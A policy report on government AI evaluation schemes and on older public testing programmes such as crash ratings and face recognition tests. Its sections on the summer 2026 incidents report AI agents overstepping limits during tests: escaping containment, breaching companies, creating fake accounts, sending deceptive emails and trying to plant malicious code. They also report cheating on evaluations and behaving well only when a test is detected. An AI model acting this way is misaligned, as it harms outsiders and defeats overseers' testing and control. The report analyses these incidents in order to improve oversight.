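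The index helps reconcile the conflicting accounts of who chose GPT-5.6's first users. The messages naming approved partners begin on 25 June, the day before the limited release, and officials said the names came from customer lists that companies had submitted. So the companies probably proposed names that officials then cleared. A firm that wasn't already a customer would have had little chance of being included.

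### An open platform with secret questions

That summer, NIST launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), a quite different scheme run by another division of the institute. It tests models on data that their developers have never seen. Anyone who accepts the participation agreement and rules can take part (NIST, 2026).

Participants can submit a model or a dataset. A model provider learns how its model compares with others on the same data. A data provider submits an original dataset that no one else can access, along with a task, and learns how the leading models perform on it. A hospital with scans it can't publish, for example, could find out which model reads them best. NIST tests models in the order they arrive, as capacity allows, but in the early phases it selects datasets by how easy they are to add and how much difference they would make.

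NIST promises a public leaderboard that lists each eligible model's name, the dataset, the task, the scores and the uncertainty. It withholds the test data because some of the data are unsuitable for public release and because a model that has seen the questions during training will score too high.

A model can score much higher on a test if the questions and answers were in its training data. Suppose a test has 200 questions and a model could solve half of them without having seen them before. If it has memorized the answers to 60, it gets those right plus half of the other 140, so its score rises from 50% to 65% with no gain in ability. Keeping the questions secret prevents this. It protects honest small firms most, because large developers collect far more data and are more likely to have included the test.

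So far the platform is tiny. It started with three image-analysis tasks and results for one model, and in the first of its four planned phases it will accept only a very limited number of additions. It also measures how well models perform useful tasks, not whether they are dangerous. But it has a combination that the other schemes lack:

| Scheme | Who can take part | Test questions | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
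| UK AISI's tests of closed models | No published criteria | Dangerous ones secret | Often pooled, some named |
| CAISI's tests of Chinese models | No application needed | Some public, some secret | Published by name |
| White House review | Rules unpublished | Classified | No published plan |
| NIST's platform | Anyone who accepts the rules | Secret | Published by name |

### How much secrecy does security require?

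The security case for secrecy is strongest for the content of tests for dangerous capabilities. To check whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent, testers need hard questions and correct answers, which together come close to instructions. Publishing them would help criminals and, as with any leaked question, spoil the test.

A start-up that builds a model for designing molecules can't run a classified test itself, so it can learn its model's result only by getting access to the institute that holds the questions. Access for small developers therefore matters more when an institute has to keep more about its tests secret.

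Secrecy about results is easier to justify before a model's release than after it. Criminals could use a published score to find the model that would help them most, and an unfixed weakness is worth hiding. But once a model is on sale, criminals can test it themselves. Security researchers who find a software flaw commonly give the software's maker about 90 days to fix it and then publish, and an institute could do the same with closed models. The danger is greater with open-weight models, because nobody can restore the safeguards that a criminal has stripped from a downloaded copy. Yet CAISI publishes results on the hacking abilities of open-weight models, so security can't be the only reason for withholding results on closed ones.

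Officials could reply that companies would stop handing over models if the test results became public. This is a serious worry where testing is voluntary, but one British case suggests that companies will tolerate some embarrassment. Nolan reported UK AISI's disclosure that in July 2026 Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5, against real people and organisations during the institute's hacking tests. The models created fake identities on the software site GitHub and sent deceptive emails to people who maintain real software.

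UK AISI had given the models internet access and switched off key safeguards for the tests, so the episode embarrassed the institute too. Other testers could learn from its account and from its plans for tighter network controls and live monitoring. Both companies later interrupted the institute's early access, but they did so at the White House's request. This is only modest evidence, because a league table of products might annoy companies more than a report of one incident.

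Buyers lose most when institutes keep test results private. A hospital choosing between GPT and Claude can read each developer's own figures but has few government results to compare them with. Federal agencies may do better, because CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, to support evaluation when agencies buy AI. Taxpayers would then be funding comparisons for government buyers that a private hospital can't see.

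The security case for keeping the rules themselves secret is weak. A developer that knew the exact threshold might train its model to score just below it, but officials have already briefed the companies most capable of doing so. Americans for Responsible Innovation compares the framework to banking supervision, where outside auditors understand how regulators define a violation. The comparison also suggests what to publish and what to keep secret, since American supervisors publish the capital rules that every bank must meet but keep their ratings of individual banks confidential.

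Jake Taylor, who was responsible for setting up CAISI at NIST, wants the government to create public, standardised testing tools, according to a court filing by Protect Democracy (2026). These tools could not include the most dangerous questions, but developers could use them to find ordinary faults long before any official saw the model. Outside researchers would also benefit, because they can't check the rules for mistakes while the rules stay secret.

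Whether to publish the names of trusted partners is a harder question. A public list would show attackers which organisations had a powerful hacking tool before everyone else, and perhaps which ones had weaknesses that needed urgent repair. It would also reveal some of the developers' customers. Publishing only the criteria for choosing partners would reveal none of this.

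## Has government testing changed what AI developers do?

OpenAI and Anthropic have strengthened their safeguards after British and American government testers found ways round them. Both companies and both governments agree on that, but nobody has measured how much of the improvement would have happened without government testing. In the summer of 2026, AI agents (systems that work through long tasks on their own) attacked real outsiders during tests of both companies' models, including one test that UK AISI ran.

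### Weaknesses found and repaired

OpenAI and Anthropic both published accounts of their government testing on 12 September 2025. OpenAI said in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that it was one of the first companies to sign a voluntary agreement. Anthropic wrote in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that both institutes had tested its systems at various stages of development. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, the testers also received internal security information, early versions of safeguards, and data on the classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests. Anthropic used the testers' findings when it changed its defences.

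The institutes give the same account. UK AISI said its work on safeguards was meant to teach governments about the risks of AI and to help leading developers make their systems more secure. NIST said tests that CAISI ran with the British institute led to "concrete security improvements" at both companies.

British officials have since described how many weaknesses the tests uncovered. In *Our 2025 year in review*, UK AISI's director, Beaumont (2025), reported that tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's protections against biological misuse had revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, and that an exercise on AI agents with the security company Grey Swan had found 62,000. In March 2026 Kanishka Narayan, a junior technology minister, told Parliament that the institute had identified "a large number" of vulnerabilities, which developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic had addressed before release. His written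 answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), contains no total. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the technology department's annual report for 2025–26, put the number from pre-deployment tests in the dozens.

The number of weaknesses found is a poor measure of safety, because it can be dozens in one exercise and 62,000 in another. These statements also don't include how serious the weaknesses were, how long they took to repair, or how many remained.

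Everyone reporting the repairs has an interest in making the testing look successful. UK AISI has a budget to justify, and the companies benefit because successful voluntary testing makes compulsory testing look less necessary. Still, a company gains little by saying that outsiders got past its safeguards unless they did, so it is credible that testers found problems and the companies fixed some of them.

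### Would the companies have found them anyway?

A government test makes a difference only if it finds a weakness the company would otherwise have missed or left unfixed. Suppose a company's own staff find 60 weaknesses in a new model, and government testers, working separately, find 20. If 15 of those 20 are already on the company's list, the government has added five to the weaknesses the company knew about.

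The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many weaknesses both teams missed. The company found 15 of the government's 20, or three-quarters. If it found the same share of all the weaknesses, its 60 imply a total of 80. The two teams together found 65, so both missed 15. The true number is probably higher, because some weaknesses are hard for everyone to find.

These numbers are invented, and officials have not given the overlap for any of the real ones. The overlap is unlikely to be complete, because Anthropic wrote that governments have unusual expertise in areas such as cybersecurity and intelligence, and a company's staff may not know which of a model's answers would be useful to a weapons programme. A published log would help a great deal. For each weakness, it would need only the dates of the report and the repair, whether the company already knew, and whether the repair passed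 a second test.

UK AISI's most striking figure is the 40-fold difference in the effort its experts needed to get past the safeguards of two models released six months apart. UK AISI chose the models, ran the tests and reported the result itself. The newer model was presumably the harder one to break, and a safeguard that takes an expert 40 times the effort to get past should deter many criminals. But with only two unnamed models to go on, outsiders can't tell whether the improvement followed a government finding, a bigger safety budget, or a design change the company had planned for years.

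One strong rival explanation is that companies were following their own safety policies. In May 2024, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to write such policies, and four more joined later. Twelve had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The policies METR studied all set thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone to develop biological weapons. A company whose newer model came close to one of its thresholds had reason to strengthen the safeguards even without government testing. Governments organised the summit, so they may deserve some credit for the policies, but this would not be an effect of testing.

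Systems that have become harder to break can still be insecure. In February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated technique that got past the best-defended systems. The amount of expert effort needed to break a system is a less reassuring measure of its security when software can do some of that work.

An older complaint is that testing led to repairs but had no effect on whether a company released its model. After an early government report on an Anthropic model, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, argued in *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* that in any other industry a failed safety test would bring a recall or a long delay. Governments did hold back models in 2026, but the orders and requests came from the Commerce Department and the White House, not the two institutes.

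### Launches without an early British test

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations in September 2026 without giving UK AISI early access, and Kelly reported a second such case within a month. If the companies considered the institute's tests essential to finishing a model, they would presumably have delayed their launches when the tests weren't available.

Anthropic was able to launch these models without the British tests, though it may still have valued them. It was responding to pressure from its own government, which wanted to test the models first. In November the House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access, disclosure of incidents, or action when a company and the government disagree about whether a model is safe.

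### Inspect and the tools built around it

The clearest evidence that government testing has influenced developers no institute tested comes from UK AISI's software. The institute released Inspect, its evaluation program, in April 2024 and added dozens of ready-made tests that November. It has since published a toolkit for isolating agents during tests, a library for experiments on controlling them, and an "Engineering Playbook" describing the rest of its testing system. The Playbook is written for anyone from a single researcher running a first evaluation to an organisation starting from scratch.

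Beaumont reported that governments, companies and academics around the world were using Inspect and the tools built on it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say its users include other institutes and independent evaluators, some of them in the United States. They think Inspect could become the industry's standard tool, which would make it cheaper to start an AI testing firm. They also expect it to give British testing firms "a distinct advantage", because those firms could hire people already trained on it. The firms that gain are mostly new, whereas sceptics fear that public testing facilities entrench incumbents.

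Whether developers use Inspect is easier to establish than whether it changes what they do, although UK AISI hasn't published a count of the companies using it. A developer can run Inspect every day without changing a model because of the results. A careful small developer gains a great deal from the software because it no longer has to build its own testing tools. But users choose the tests and pass marks themselves, so a careless developer can use Inspect to produce a flattering score.

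### Institutes abroad and advice without force

The British model has also spread to other governments. Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States belong to a network of institutes set up in 2024. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network met in Seoul in July 2026, around the time it completed its first joint guidance on good evaluation.

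Joint guidance could save developers money if it stops governments from each asking for different tests. For now, it mostly covers how evaluators should do their own work, and its effect on developers is indirect.

In October, UK AISI addressed developers directly in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), which sets out the practices it considers most urgent for companies building the strongest models. It argued that AI had outpaced several of the ways companies manage risk, and that dangers now appear during development, before anyone outside the company can use the model. This is a significant change of subject for AISI, which is best known for testing nearly finished models.

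The institute wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements". It hopes to develop best practice with the industry, which might later inform formal technical standards. Giving developers a say is useful because they know what is practical, but it also gives the companies with the closest ties to UK AISI the most influence over what everybody may eventually have to do. Carmakers and transport operators similarly helped to write Singapore's guidelines for automated vehicles. The proposals date only from 12 October 2026, so it is too early to know whether developers will follow advice that nobody enforces.

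Companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's safety chapter commits signatories with the riskiest models to using independent outside evaluators as well as their own staff. A company is exempt if its model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if it has searched for a qualified evaluator without success.

This makes outside testing a safety norm for releasing powerful models in Europe. However, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that the Code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice. They write that evaluators often get limited access to the model, little information and little time. One company could give its testers a version without safeguards for two months while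 another gave them the finished product for three days, and both could call the access appropriate.

EU officials will have to judge such cases. A commentary on artificialintelligenceact.eu raised the concern that the EU would struggle to hire people to do this, since UK AISI recruits faster than governments usually do and pays technical staff more. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that even the best current outside assessments lack features that are standard in more established industries. The Code may owe something to the British and American institutes, but the EU was writing rules for AI before either existed, so it's hard to credit government testing with much of it.

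### The incidents of summer 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked another company during a test. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that by the end of July, Anthropic had revealed that its Claude models had also got out of a test and breached three companies. In both cases, the agents were trying to achieve their tests' objectives.

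Both companies had had agreements with government institutes since 2024, yet after two years of testing they had evidently not learned to contain their own agents. That counts against the supporters' case, though perhaps less than it first appears, because most of the institutes' published work covered models' capabilities and the strength of their safeguards, not the security of companies' own test environments. UK AISI had only recently started to examine the companies' internal monitoring systems, and published its first lessons from that work on 23 July.

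Irregular, an outside evaluator, tests whether AI models can run cyberattacks on their own. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, it traces most of the problems it found to faulty controls on internet access. Models acted as though they were in a simulation when they were not. Irregular defends giving agents some internet access because real attackers use the internet, and a test without it may underestimate the danger.

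Anthropic stopped its external cybersecurity testing and resumed it after adding new controls. One of these controls, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*, is a classifier that watches for a model trying to escape or unexpectedly reaching the internet. The classifier can block the action, end the task and alert a person. The company also searched the records of earlier internal tests for similar escapes.

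### UK AISI's own incident

The British institute then had to make a similar admission in early August, when it published its report on the 19 unsanctioned actions by Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It had discovered the activity on 28 July, when its security team saw unusual data leaving a test system, and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) contains enough detail to work out how the actions were distributed. To compare two simulated computer networks, the institute ran seven models on them, 122 times in all.

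| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The runs were not independent, so they do not show that Mythos 5 misbehaves about a fifth of the time. One agent left public messages offering to help others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left. Most of the 19 actions came from a single agent's sustained effort. The five other models had only about nine runs each, too few to rule out similar behavior in any of them.

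UK AISI found that no harm resulted, but it acknowledged that several cases had come close to causing harm. The worst attempt was to get malicious code into a public software project, and it failed because a human reviewer was suspicious.

The institute acknowledged that its own test setup played a part. It had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters, which was common practice in tests of how dangerous a model can be. But some runs also had faulty instructions that made the task look impossible within its limits, though agents overstepped in runs with correct instructions too. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people, because earlier models had not seemed to need that instruction. The institute admitted that it had not reconsidered the risk quickly enough as models improved.

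The institute had some warning, because a week before the alert it had reported finding cheating in all its cyber evaluations. It had published its toolkit for isolating agents almost a year earlier, and it already used fine-grained network controls in all its other tests. So a good public method does not guarantee good practice, even at the institute that wrote it.

### The pause and the restart

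UK AISI suspended its highest-risk cyber tests while it made three changes. Its staff must now justify giving agents internet access, which used to be the default in such tests. New monitoring tracks tests in real time and can block actions that go out of bounds. The institute also reviewed its test designs, assuming that a capable model may try to exceed its instructions. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the National Cyber Security Centre helped, and the institute resumed most of its testing in the week of 1 October.

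The pause lasted about two months, a setback for an institute whose value depends on testing models before release. The pause ended during the 17 days when the White House was asking American companies to withhold new models from the institute.

The institute also investigated why the agents had behaved this way. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation. In its written reasoning, the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. They recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence even when a model appears to think that nothing is real, which would stop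 developers from using that belief as an excuse.

Anthropic ran its own analysis and judged the behaviour severe, according to Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026). Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models tested in both investigations, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The two sides disagree about whether newer models did better because training had improved or because the models were more aware that they were being tested. The second explanation would undermine much of the institutes' work, because a model could pass their tests by behaving well only when it detects them.

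On 28 September UK AISI reported that OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. OpenAI had probably done much of the work on Astra before the July incidents, so this doesn't prove that the company ignored them. But two years of government testing and a very public warning had not produced steady improvement in this behaviour.

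### Did the openness set a norm?

About a week after discovering the incident, UK AISI published an account of it, including its own mistakes, so that other evaluators could learn from it. It said it planned to have METR review the incident independently. Few organisations volunteer so much about a failure so quickly. Anthropic also published an analysis of the same events, so outsiders could compare the two.

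However, OpenAI's and Anthropic's incidents were already public when the institute's report appeared, and the British example may not have influenced Anthropic's changes to its own testing. If there is a norm of disclosing such incidents, the companies helped to start it. The Australian government's cyber security website now has guidance titled *Securing AI testing environments*, and the Commons committee listed the lack of compulsory incident reporting among ten gaps in Britain's rules.

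All three organisations would also have found it hard to keep their incidents quiet. The companies that OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents breached had good reason to investigate, and UK AISI's agents had left their attempt on a public website, where a software maintainer had already challenged it. The organisations may have reported the incidents out of honesty, or because they expected to be caught.

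UK AISI and Anthropic have both searched records of their past tests for similar behaviour. Outsiders would not otherwise know about anything they found, so publishing those cases would be much better evidence that openness has become a habit.

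## What do older public testing programmes show when their effects are measured?

Older testing programmes give firmer evidence than the new facilities because they have run long enough for researchers to compare test results with what happened afterwards. Drivers are more likely to survive a head-on crash in a car that scored well in government tests. In an Indian experiment, auditors reported pollution far more honestly when the factories they inspected no longer chose or paid them, and the factories then polluted less. Three other programmes, for face recognition, drones and financial start-ups, helped firms test products or raise money, but researchers have not shown how much the programmes added to safety.

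### Face recognition tests that anyone can enter

NIST has run public tests of face recognition software for more than twenty years. Police forces and border agencies use the software, and a wrong match can put an innocent person under suspicion.

*Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) reported results for 127 algorithms from 39 companies and one university. Any organisation in the world could take part for free, but developers had to pay their own engineers to make the software work with NIST's interface. Developers submitted compiled programs, so NIST could run them without seeing how they worked. NIST tested them on photographs that developers could not see, mainly 26.6 million police portraits of 12.3 million people.

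NIST published every result under the developer's name. Error rates for the same task ranged from a few tenths of a percent to more than 50%, and Grother and colleagues wrote that some developers' algorithms should not be deployed.

In 2018 NIST also repeated its 2013 test exactly. The software had to find a person among 1.6 million people, and a search counted as a miss if the right person was not the top match. The best algorithm of October 2013, from the Japanese company NEC, missed 4.1% of the time. The best of June 2018, from Microsoft, missed 0.23% of the time, about an eighteenth as often. NIST rounded the gain to "20 times better" between 2014, when it published the older scores, and 2018.

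The gain was smaller under stricter conditions. When NIST allowed only one false alarm per thousand searches for people who were not in the collection, the best miss rate fell from 9.7% to 1.6%. Yitu, a Chinese company founded in 2012, won that test. In 2018, at least 28 developers had algorithms that beat the best from 2013, so the improvement was not confined to a few large firms.

NIST's testing probably did not cause most of these gains. Grother and colleagues attribute them to deep neural networks, which replaced older methods across the industry. NIST ran similar tests between 2010 and 2013, when NEC cut its misses by about 30% and the other active developers cut theirs by about 10%, so the testing can't explain why progress suddenly sped up later.

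Public testing may still have helped. HSToday's *Identity Technology Challenges Are Accelerating Long-Term Results, S&T Says* describes government trials of several identity technologies, in which face recognition did best. The article suggests this could be because the government had independently tested face recognition for decades and given developers their results. But face recognition also has many commercial uses, which attracted research money that the other technologies lacked.

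The tests have given buyers information they would have struggled to collect themselves. In December 2019 NIST published a report, listed in its *Face Technology Evaluations*, on demographic differences in nearly 200 face recognition algorithms. Many algorithms wrongly matched photos of two different people more often when the faces were Asian or African American than when they were white, and the gap varied widely between developers, which a single average score would have hidden. A police force could use the results to avoid the worst products, and a developer with a small gap could prove it to customers.

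The programme now runs continuously, and each developer can submit an algorithm every four months. NIST suspended it in August 2025 (Biometric Update, *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade*) but was publishing results again by January 2026. That month an Entrust algorithm rose from 289th place to 178th in one category (Biometric Update, *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE*). In August 2026 the established French company IDEMIA announced that it had come first in searches of police photos (ID Tech Wire, *IDEMIA reports top placements in latest NIST face recognition tests*, 2026).

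New developers still join NIST's facial recognition evaluations. Three Asian companies entered in one 2024 round, although the leaders were mostly the same as before, according to Biometric Update's *NIST facial recognition evaluations showcase accuracy gains, new developers*. An open test gives entrants a chance to win, and it can't reasonably be expected to do more.

NIST's 2026 platform for AI models borrows this design. The design suits health AI that reads scans, because each scan has a correct answer and the software can run on the tester's computers. It suits automated vehicles less well, because what happens next on a road depends on how the vehicle drives. Tests for dangerous abilities in AI models could adopt open entry more easily than the publication of named scores.

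Although NIST's 2018 face recognition test was open, several companies that said they had the technology did not take part, nor did most universities working on it, so NIST could not show how their software compared with the software it tested.

### Crash ratings and deaths on the road

NHTSA began its public crash tests with model year 1979, at 35 miles an hour, five miles an hour faster than the legally required test. The agency measured the forces on belted dummies but set no pass mark.

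Checking whether the scores predict deaths is hard because drivers differ as much as cars do. Among cars from model years 1985 to 1987, the Chevrolet Corvette had 520 deaths a year per million registered cars and the Volvo 740/760 had 60. Most of that gap comes from who drives the two cars and how. *Correlation of NCAP Performance with Fatality Risk in Actual Head-On Collisions* (Kahane, 1994), an NHTSA study, dealt with this problem by looking only at head-on collisions between two cars. Once the cars have collided, it hardly matters which driver was reckless, and survival depends mainly on the cars' weights, the drivers' age and sex, and how well each car protects its occupants.

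Kahane found 396 collisions in which both drivers wore seat belts, at least one of them died, and NHTSA had tested both car models or near-identical ones. He calculated how many driver deaths to expect from the cars' weights and the drivers' age and sex alone, and compared that with the number who died.

For example, in 125 of the collisions one car had a chest reading above 56 g in the laboratory test (56 times the force of gravity) and the other had a reading of 56 g or less. Kahane expected 68.2 deaths in the cars with high readings, but 80 drivers died. He expected 77.6 in the cars with low readings, but only 74 died. The reduction in risk for drivers of the better cars was:

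1 − (74/80) / (77.6/68.2) = 0.19, or 19%

Combining the head, chest and thigh readings into one score distinguished safer cars from less safe ones more clearly. In a crash between two cars of equal weight, the driver of the car with a good combined score was 20% to 25% less likely to die than the other driver. Cars with exceptionally good scores were not significantly safer than average ones, so the test was better at identifying bad cars than at ranking good ones.

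European studies have found similar patterns with far more data. Euro NCAP, which several European governments support along with motoring and consumer groups, gives cars up to five stars. *How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks?* (Lie and Tingvall, 2002) compared cars that had crashed into each other and found that those with three or four stars were about 30% safer than those with two stars or no rating. The difference for minor injuries was not significant. *Developments in car crash safety and comparisons between results from Euro NCAP*, by Kullgren, Axelsson and colleagues, analysed 202,360 Swedish two-car crashes and found that the risk of fatal injury was 40% lower in five-star cars than in two-star cars, with a margin of error of 16 percentage points.

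### Did published scores change the cars?

A test can predict deaths without preventing any. Crash ratings save lives only if buyers choose better cars or manufacturers build them.

American cars improved after the testing began. The share with a poor combined score fell from 49% in model years 1979 to 1982 to 9% in 1987 to 1991, and the risk of death for belted drivers in head-on crashes fell by 24%. But Kahane warned that his study could not prove that the ratings caused these improvements. A federal standard that required automatic protection, such as air bags, was also pushing carmakers to make cars safer.

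NHTSA's rollover ratings provide a little more evidence. Five years after the ratings took effect, only one model, the Ford Explorer Sport Trac, scored as low as two stars, according to the Transparency Policy Project. The project saw this as an early sign that the ratings encouraged safer designs, although better stability technology was also spreading at the time.

Private tests provide better evidence. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, started frontal crash tests in 1995. Scores improved steadily in models redesigned after that year, with no sign of improvement before. *Reducing informational asymmetry impacts choices and improves safety* (Sheehan-Connor, 2022) concludes that carmakers responded to the institute's tests with safer vehicles and that consumers bought more of the highly rated ones. *Crash test dummies*, an older study of the tests shown on national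 television, found no effect on market shares or share prices. Buyers may respond slowly, or carmakers may act because they expect buyers to respond.

The institute's tests have the clearest effect on design, and they were privately funded, which complicates the case for public funding. Insurers had good reason to fund them because they bear the cost of injuries, but it is harder to find an industry that bears the cost when a hacker uses an AI model.

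Published scores also encourage firms to design for the test. UCLA Anderson Review, summarising research by Wu on a crash-test dummy from the 1990s, reports that some companies design only to meet the regulator's measure. A car designed for a frontal barrier test at 35 miles an hour might give its occupants little protection in a side impact. The same problem could arise with tests that use a fixed list of driving scenarios or questions about hazardous chemistry.

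Crash ratings don't carry over neatly to automated vehicles. Kahane's method works because it removes the effect of driving from the comparison, but driving is what regulators most need to judge in an automated vehicle. His Corvette and Volvo example is more relevant, because a robotaxi that keeps to quiet streets in good weather will have a low crash rate whatever its software is like. Researchers would therefore need to compare vehicles in the same places and conditions.

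The main obstacle to similar studies of medical devices and AI models is the lack of outcome data. Kahane had a federal record of every fatal crash since 1975. A study of AI models would need a record of serious incidents and the model involved in each, and a study of devices would need each patient's outcome along with the device's test results.

### Drone test sites and the data nobody analysed

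Among these older programmes, the six drone test sites that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) selected in 2013 most resemble the proving grounds for automated vehicles. The FAA added a seventh in 2016. Universities and state bodies run the sites, and firms pay to use them. The FAA gave the sites no money for general operations, so they relied on these fees, state funds, research grants and commercial investment.

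The drone test sites were useful to their clients, according to *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2020), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The sites had served more than 440 public and private users, and 11 of the 18 users GAO interviewed said that a site had significantly helped their research and development. For example, an insurance company worked with the Virginia site for over a year to show that it could safely fly drones over people and out of the operator's sight. They studied dangers such as a drone losing power above a house. In November 2018 the FAA let the company fly drones this way to inspect claims in sparsely populated areas across the country.

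Clients were paying in large part for legal permission to fly, because the sites held FAA authorisations that would have taken a firm longer to get for itself. In August 2016 the FAA began to allow simple flights by small drones without individual approval, and the sites' logged test flights fell from 6,008 that year to 2,788 in 2018. Some sites said the remaining projects were bigger and more complex. Even so, the general rule helped many small operators more than access to a test site did.

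The FAA made less use of the sites than its clients did. It collected data on 14,917 flights between April 2015 and the end of 2018, including accidents and whether a drone had lost contact with its pilot. Combined with the weather, time of day and type of drone, these records might have shown which flights were riskiest. In 2016 the FAA planned to analyse the data and share the findings by September. More than three years later, GAO found that the FAA had no analysis plan and had used data from the sites directly in only a few cases.

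FAA officials partly blamed the law, saying they could not direct the sites' research, or demand data beyond basic safety and operational records, without paying for it. They also feared revealing clients' secrets and seeming to promote the chosen sites. They compiled a yearly "fact book" linking the research to the FAA's plans, but only FAA staff could read it. Thirteen of the 18 users told GAO there was too little public information about research at the sites.

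The Transportation Department disputed GAO's account, and the FAA agreed only partly to the recommendation on data because it could not share data that belonged to private users, according to Federal Times' *The FAA's use of drone program data doesn't fly with the GAO* (2020). GAO replied that the FAA could explain what it was learning without disclosing proprietary data. By the end of 2020 the FAA had written an analysis plan and improved its website, and GAO closed both recommendations as implemented. The closures show that the FAA had a plan, but not whether its analysis changed any safety rule.

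One benefit reached firms that never used a site. The FAA had given the sites broader permission to fly, and after seeing that they remained safe, it gave other operators more flexibility too. This made flying easier for those operators, but not necessarily safer.

FAA's *UAS Test Site Program* lists nine sites as of July 2026. When it announced the two newest, the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) said more sites would help the FAA gather "critical safety data", but the difficulty was never in collecting data. Michigan's tracks, and any AI institute that files its results internally, likewise need somebody at the regulator with the job of analysing their results and a reason to do it.

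### Britain's sandbox and money for new firms

The other programmes provide little evidence on whether public support helps new firms compete, but the regulatory sandbox run by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) provides more. It lets selected firms try new financial products on real customers under the FCA's supervision. Many of these firms are "fintechs", technology companies that offer services such as payments or lending.

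*Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) examined how entering the FCA's sandbox affected firms. The FCA admitted firms in groups over several years, which allows researchers to compare firms that had already entered with similar firms that had not yet done so. Entry increased the capital that firms raised by 15% and their probability of raising any by 50%, so a firm with a 10% chance of raising money in a given period would have a chance of about 15%. Firms in the sandbox were also more likely to survive, and they patented more.

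*How regulatory sandboxes help fintechs raise funding*, a VoxEU article by the same researchers, suggests that a sandbox might help because investors hold back when they can't easily tell whether a new financial product is good or whether the regulator will allow it. A firm that the FCA has reviewed and accepted is a less risky investment. Sceptics of public testing worry about this endorsement effect, but here it helped young firms, which have the least reputation of their own.

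Some of the effect could come from which firms took part. A company may apply when it is about to grow anyway, and the FCA picks the applicants it finds promising. Staggered admission reduces this problem but, unlike random selection, does not remove it. Rejected firms could also find it harder to raise money if investors treat rejection as a bad sign. Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, found evidence of benefits beyond the participants, which makes it less likely that the sandbox simply moved money from one start-up to another.

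Neither capital nor patents measure safety. Investors might back a sandbox firm because its product is safer or because its legal position is clearer. A useful follow-up would compare complaints, fraud and customers' losses at sandbox firms with those at similar firms that had not taken part.

The result applies best to medical devices, because investors in a small firm in the MHRA's AI Airlock, like investors in a fintech, don't know what the regulator will decide. The effect may be weaker for automated vehicles, since testing and running a fleet costs far more than launching a payments app. For AI models, official attention has mostly gone to companies such as OpenAI and Google, which have no trouble attracting investors. If a government test does work as a signal to investors, it would be far more useful to a start-up that currently can't get one.

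### Gujarat: who pays the auditor

The strongest study in this group concerns factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. It is the only one of the five that uses random assignment, and the only one that tests whether inspectors tell the truth.

Since 1996 Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollution in its air emissions and waste water. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees, but competition had driven the average price down to about 24,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

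Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator on an alternative. They took all 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat that were subject to these audits, and randomly chose about half for a new system:

1. The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
2. A central pool paid each auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees.
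3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, on unannounced visits soon after the audit.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The repeat readings also showed that auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit, often placing them just below it. For particulates, which damage the lungs, they reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit when the true share was 59%, according to Duflo and colleagues.

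Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the improvement held when the researchers compared each firm with itself. The improvement therefore came from the same firms behaving differently when the factory could neither choose them nor set their pay, rather than from finding more honest auditors.

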